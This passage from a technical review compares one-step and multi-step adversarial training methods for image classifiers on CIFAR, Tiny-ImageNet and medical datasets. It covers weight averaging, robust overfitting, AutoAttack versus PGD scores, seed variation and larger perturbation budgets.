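LIET's lead of 0.11 points on Tiny-ImageNet is smaller than the variation between seeds, so the two methods are effectively tied there. GradAlign took longer than PGD training on Tiny-ImageNet. Small differences in training time mean little, since LIET finished 10% sooner on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, although both datasets have the same number of images at the same size.

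### Weight averaging and the PGD baseline

On CIFAR-10, 14 of the 18 one-step methods in the benchmark score higher under AutoAttack than plain PGD training, but none reaches the score of PGD training with weight averaging. The 14 higher scores therefore don't show that a weaker training attack usually produces a more robust network.

Weight averaging keeps a second set of weights, a running average in which each new batch counts for only 0.05%, so it mostly reflects the latest 2,000 batches, or about five epochs. Each batch pulls the weights in a slightly different direction, and averaging cancels much of this back-and-forth movement. Averaging requires no extra passes through the network, and PGD training took only 1% longer with it in the benchmark. The averaged model scored 6.2 points higher under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy was three points lower.

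Pan and Yao write that they applied weight averaging and label smoothing to every method, but they also report separate rows for PGD with and without averaging. Plain PGD was probably the only method trained without averaging, which takes extra memory to store a second set of weights. On CIFAR-10, plain PGD peaked at 1.30 GB, while averaged PGD and plain FGSM both peaked at 1.39 GB and every other method used at least that much. According to the Pan and Yao project page, each run loads a common settings file and then a file for the particular method, so averaging could have been turned off for plain PGD alone.

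It seems that even plain FGSM, the weakest one-step method, used weight averaging and plain PGD did not. When Pan retrained plain FGSM under the benchmark's protocol, its current weights lost their robustness around epoch 20. The benchmark still lists it at 37.28% under AutoAttack, which Pan attributes to the averaged weights. Plain PGD may also have lacked label smoothing, in which case averaging accounts for only part of the 6.2 points.

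Averaged PGD is the fairer baseline, but the comparison now favours the fast methods, because LIET adds a consistency term to the loss and the benchmark's PGD training does not. Such terms can matter a good deal. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, lp-FGSM scored 46.77% under the benchmark's protocol by itself and 49.62% with a noisy start and a consistency term.

LIET's half-point deficit therefore reflects both its one-step attack and its improved loss, since the multi-step method it is compared with uses an ordinary loss. N-FGSM also uses the ordinary loss, so its deficit of 2.7 points is probably closer to the drop in robustness caused by the one-step attack. Comparing LIET with PGD training that uses LIET's loss would measure that drop more directly.

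### Robust overfitting

Long adversarial training can lower robustness even if the network never collapses. This problem, called robust overfitting, occurs when a large network learns over many epochs to resist the perturbations specific to each training image but learns little that carries over to new images. Robust overfitting lowered robust accuracy by about five points in Wei and colleagues' multi-step training on CIFAR-10.

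Robust overfitting also affects one-step training. Mehouachi and Jabari trained networks with lp-FGSM for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. None collapsed, but robust accuracy declined slowly in the later epochs. They recommend stopping early or using a cyclic learning rate.

A shorter schedule may therefore improve robustness as well as save time. Wong and colleagues trained a network with PGD-7 for 40 epochs, and it scored 50.69% under PGD-50 with ten restarts. De Jorge and colleagues trained with PGD-10 for 30 epochs and got 51.33% on the same test. The benchmark's plain PGD network, which is nearly the same size, trained for 100 epochs and reached only 46.31% under PGD-50. Robust overfitting could explain much of the difference, but other settings also differed, and choosing the best checkpoint should have limited the effect of overfitting.

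This complicates the benchmark's timings, because every method trains for 100 epochs even if fewer would be enough. Forty epochs of PGD training with averaging would take about 2,800 seconds, only 8% longer than LIET's full run. If PGD kept most of its 50.49% on that schedule, LIET would have almost no advantage left. But LIET might also do just as well with fewer epochs. Testing this would require running each method for several training lengths, as Wong and colleagues did for their 45% target.

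### A one-step method level with PGD

After the benchmark appeared, Pan reported a one-step method that matches averaged PGD on CIFAR-10. The method resets the weights to their average when robustness drops. It reached 50.45 ± 0.20% accuracy under AutoAttack over four seeds. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with about two hours for PGD training and 0.7 to 0.8 for the strongest older one-step methods. It takes longer than the older one-step methods because its loss compares the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, which requires a third forward pass per batch.

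On the harder datasets the method scored higher than averaged PGD, with 27.15% against 26.90% on CIFAR-100 and 20.47% against 19.77% on Tiny-ImageNet. None of those runs triggered a reset, so the gains came from the extra loss terms, whose weights Pan had to tune for each dataset. With its CIFAR-10 weight, the main term lowered AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 11.20%. A smaller weight gave an average of 26.10%, and further adjustment raised this to 27.15%.

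That last adjustment gained about one point, four times the method's lead over PGD on CIFAR-100. Pan took the PGD results from the benchmark and did not tune PGD in the same way. He also lists AutoAttack scores for 11 combinations of weights on CIFAR-100, and if he used those scores to choose among them, the final figure is slightly too high. The CIFAR-100 result is good evidence that a one-step method can be about as robust as PGD training, but only weak evidence that it is more robust. The lead of 0.7 points on Tiny-ImageNet is harder to attribute to tuning, since Pan tried few settings there.

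### PGD scores and AutoAttack scores

Many papers on fast training report accuracy under PGD, which tends to favour one-step methods. In the benchmark's CIFAR-10 results, seven one-step methods beat averaged PGD training under PGD-50, but none does under AutoAttack.

| Training | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 46.31% | 44.33% | 2.0 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 54.17% | 50.49% | 3.7 |
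| Free | 48.83% | 44.34% | 4.5 |
| N-FGSM | 53.07% | 47.77% | 5.3 |
| LIET | 55.97% | 49.99% | 6.0 |
| SSAT | 51.46% | 38.33% | 13.1 |

SSAT, Kim and colleagues' method of varying the step length, looks about as robust as N-FGSM under PGD-50 but is more than nine points less robust under AutoAttack.

These differences probably arise because ordinary PGD follows the cross-entropy loss with a fixed step size. Gradient masking does not seem to be the general cause. On Pan's successful networks, AutoAttack's two self-adjusting versions of PGD found nearly every failure, and the other two attacks, one of which needs no gradients, changed the score by at most 0.02 points.

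The gap between PGD-50 and AutoAttack accuracy is far larger in a network that has collapsed. Two of Pan's runs without resets ended with about 25% accuracy under PGD-50 and 7.5% under AutoAttack, but over 92% on clean images. Judged by PGD-50 alone, these networks would seem to have kept half of their robustness.

### Variation between seeds

An average over three runs can hide a failed run. ELLE's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25.27 points, which two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce. For FGSM-RS, two runs at about 46% and one at about 37% would fit the results, and plain FGSM also scores 37% after a collapse.

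Mehouachi and Jabari give separate results for their three runs with an FGSM step and a consistency term. The three networks averaged 45.96% under AutoAttack, but this average does not represent any of them because one run collapsed. The collapsed run scored 39.21% at its best checkpoint, and the other two averaged 49.34%.

FGSM-RS can still save time when failed runs have to be repeated. If one run in three fails, a user needs one and a half runs on average to get a good network, which takes 41% as long as averaged PGD training. But the user has to notice the failure, and a short PGD test may not reveal it.

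A method that is stable on one dataset may not be stable on another. NuAT is a one-step method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. It had the highest AutoAttack score of any one-step method in the benchmark on CIFAR-10, at 50.10 ± 0.18%, but on CIFAR-100 it scored 14.41%, the lowest of all 21 methods. Pan found the same weakness in his own method, which uses NuAT's penalty, and had to reduce the penalty's weight to fix it.

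### Clean accuracy

Most of the accuracy LIET gives up is on unmodified images. On CIFAR-100, it comes within 0.3 points of averaged PGD under AutoAttack but classifies only 50.47% of unmodified images correctly, compared with 57.62% for averaged PGD. Its clean accuracy is also 3.3 points lower on Tiny-ImageNet and 1.7 points lower on CIFAR-10.

Other fast methods make the opposite trade. GAT, which also penalises differences between outputs, reaches 85.10% clean and 49.15% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10. That is 2.7 points higher than averaged PGD on clean images and 1.3 points lower on attacked ones. On these figures, GAT makes fewer mistakes in use unless attackers alter more than about two thirds of the images. Both differences are larger on CIFAR-100, where GAT gains 7.9 points of clean accuracy and loses 4.8 points of robust accuracy.

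### Larger perturbation budgets

At small budgets the choice of one-step method hardly matters. Mehouachi and Jabari compared five of them on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10, using PGD-50 with ten restarts:

| ε | lp-FGSM | N-FGSM | GradAlign | ZeroGrad | FGSM-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 80.84% | 81.42% | 81.32% | 81.41% | 80.91% |
| 8/255 | 51.31% | 49.51% | 50.12% | 48.32% | 0.00% |
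| 12/255 | 41.09% | 36.82% | 35.16% | 28.26% | 0.00% |
| 16/255 | 37.16% | 25.11% | 26.24% | 14.66% | 0.00% |

The methods differ in robustness by at most 0.6 points at 2/255 but by much more at 16/255. ZeroGrad still classifies 75.43% of clean images correctly at the largest budget, more than any of the others, so its clean accuracy doesn't show how much robustness it has lost.

The comparison does not include PGD training. Song and Liu (2024) report CIFAR-10 results for it at 16/255 in *Fast adversarial training method based on data augmentation and label noise*. Their PGD-trained network scored 33.67% under PGD-50 and their FGSM-RS network 20.37%, a gap of 13.3 points. The PGD-trained network was also more accurate on clean images, at 65.21% against 50.11%. De Jorge and colleagues found a gap of only about five points in robust accuracy at 8/255.

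The choice of test also matters more at large perturbation budgets. Song and Liu's PGD-trained network scored 40.55% under PGD-10 but 26.25% under AutoAttack, a drop of 14 points. The benchmark's plain PGD network, trained and tested at 8/255, dropped only four points between the same two tests.

### Datasets other than CIFAR

Even at 8/255, the loss can be large on unfamiliar data. The developers of *SORA* tested one-step methods on PathMNIST, the set of tissue images, with four networks. The best one-step method trailed PGD-10 training every time:

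| Network | Best one-step method | Its AutoAttack accuracy | PGD-10 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | SORA | 35.54% | 50.70% |
| ResNet-18 | SORA | 38.94% | 48.41% |
| WideResNet-28 | SORA | 31.73% | 49.47% |
| SENet-18 | ELLE | 39.88% | 46.98% |

Yet on TissueMNIST, another medical image set, N-FGSM nearly matched PGD-10 training on the PreActResNet-18, scoring 48.15% against 48.56%. FGSM-RS collapsed to 0.12% on the same data.

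With a small vision transformer, the gap between one-step and multi-step training still depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, FGSM-RS and PGD-2 training tied at 22.21% under AutoAttack. On PathMNIST, PGD-2 reached 43.09% and the best one-step method 25.74%. A one-step method that does well on CIFAR therefore may not suit a new dataset. Teymourian and colleagues suggest multi-step training when computation is not a major concern.

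### The most robust CIFAR-10 models

All these differences are small compared with the gap to the most robust CIFAR-10 models. The best model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison, a very large network, has 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 93.6% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy is about 25 points higher than that of averaged PGD training in the benchmark, and its clean accuracy is about 11 points higher.

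According to Pan and Yao, the leading models differ from the benchmark's ResNet-18 in architecture, in the length or other details of their training, and in their use of hundreds of millions of generated images. The leaderboard therefore does not show how many of the 25 points come from any one of these differences, or whether the choice of attack contributed anything.

In the benchmark, PGD training with averaging took 1.4 milliseconds per image, so one pass through 100 million generated images would take a ResNet-18 about 40 hours on the same hardware. A WideResNet-32-10 needs about 12 times as many multiplications, so the same pass would take it roughly 20 days. At LIET's speed, the ResNet-18 would need about 15 hours. A one-step method would save far more time here than on 50,000 images, but the benchmark allows no extra data, so LIET's half-point loss may not hold at this scale.

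Researchers also disagree about how much of the leading models' advantage is real. Pan and Yao warn that generated training images may inflate the scores. Some of the hundreds of millions of generated images may closely resemble test images, and a network trained on near-copies would score better on those test images than on new ones. Pan and three colleagues raised the same concern about RobustBench in 2025.

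Resemblance between generated images and test images is less of a concern if the image generator learned only from the training set. The generator then never had access to the test images, and any resemblance arises because the training and test sets show the same kinds of objects, such as cars and frogs. Extra data is meant to cover more of the possible pictures of these objects. The concern is more serious if the generator learned from outside collections that might contain the test images or near-duplicates of them.

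Fresh test images, like those DAWNBench's organisers collected for ImageNet, would help to show whether the present scores are inflated. They would be if models trained on generated images lost much more robust accuracy on a new CIFAR-style test set than models trained without them.
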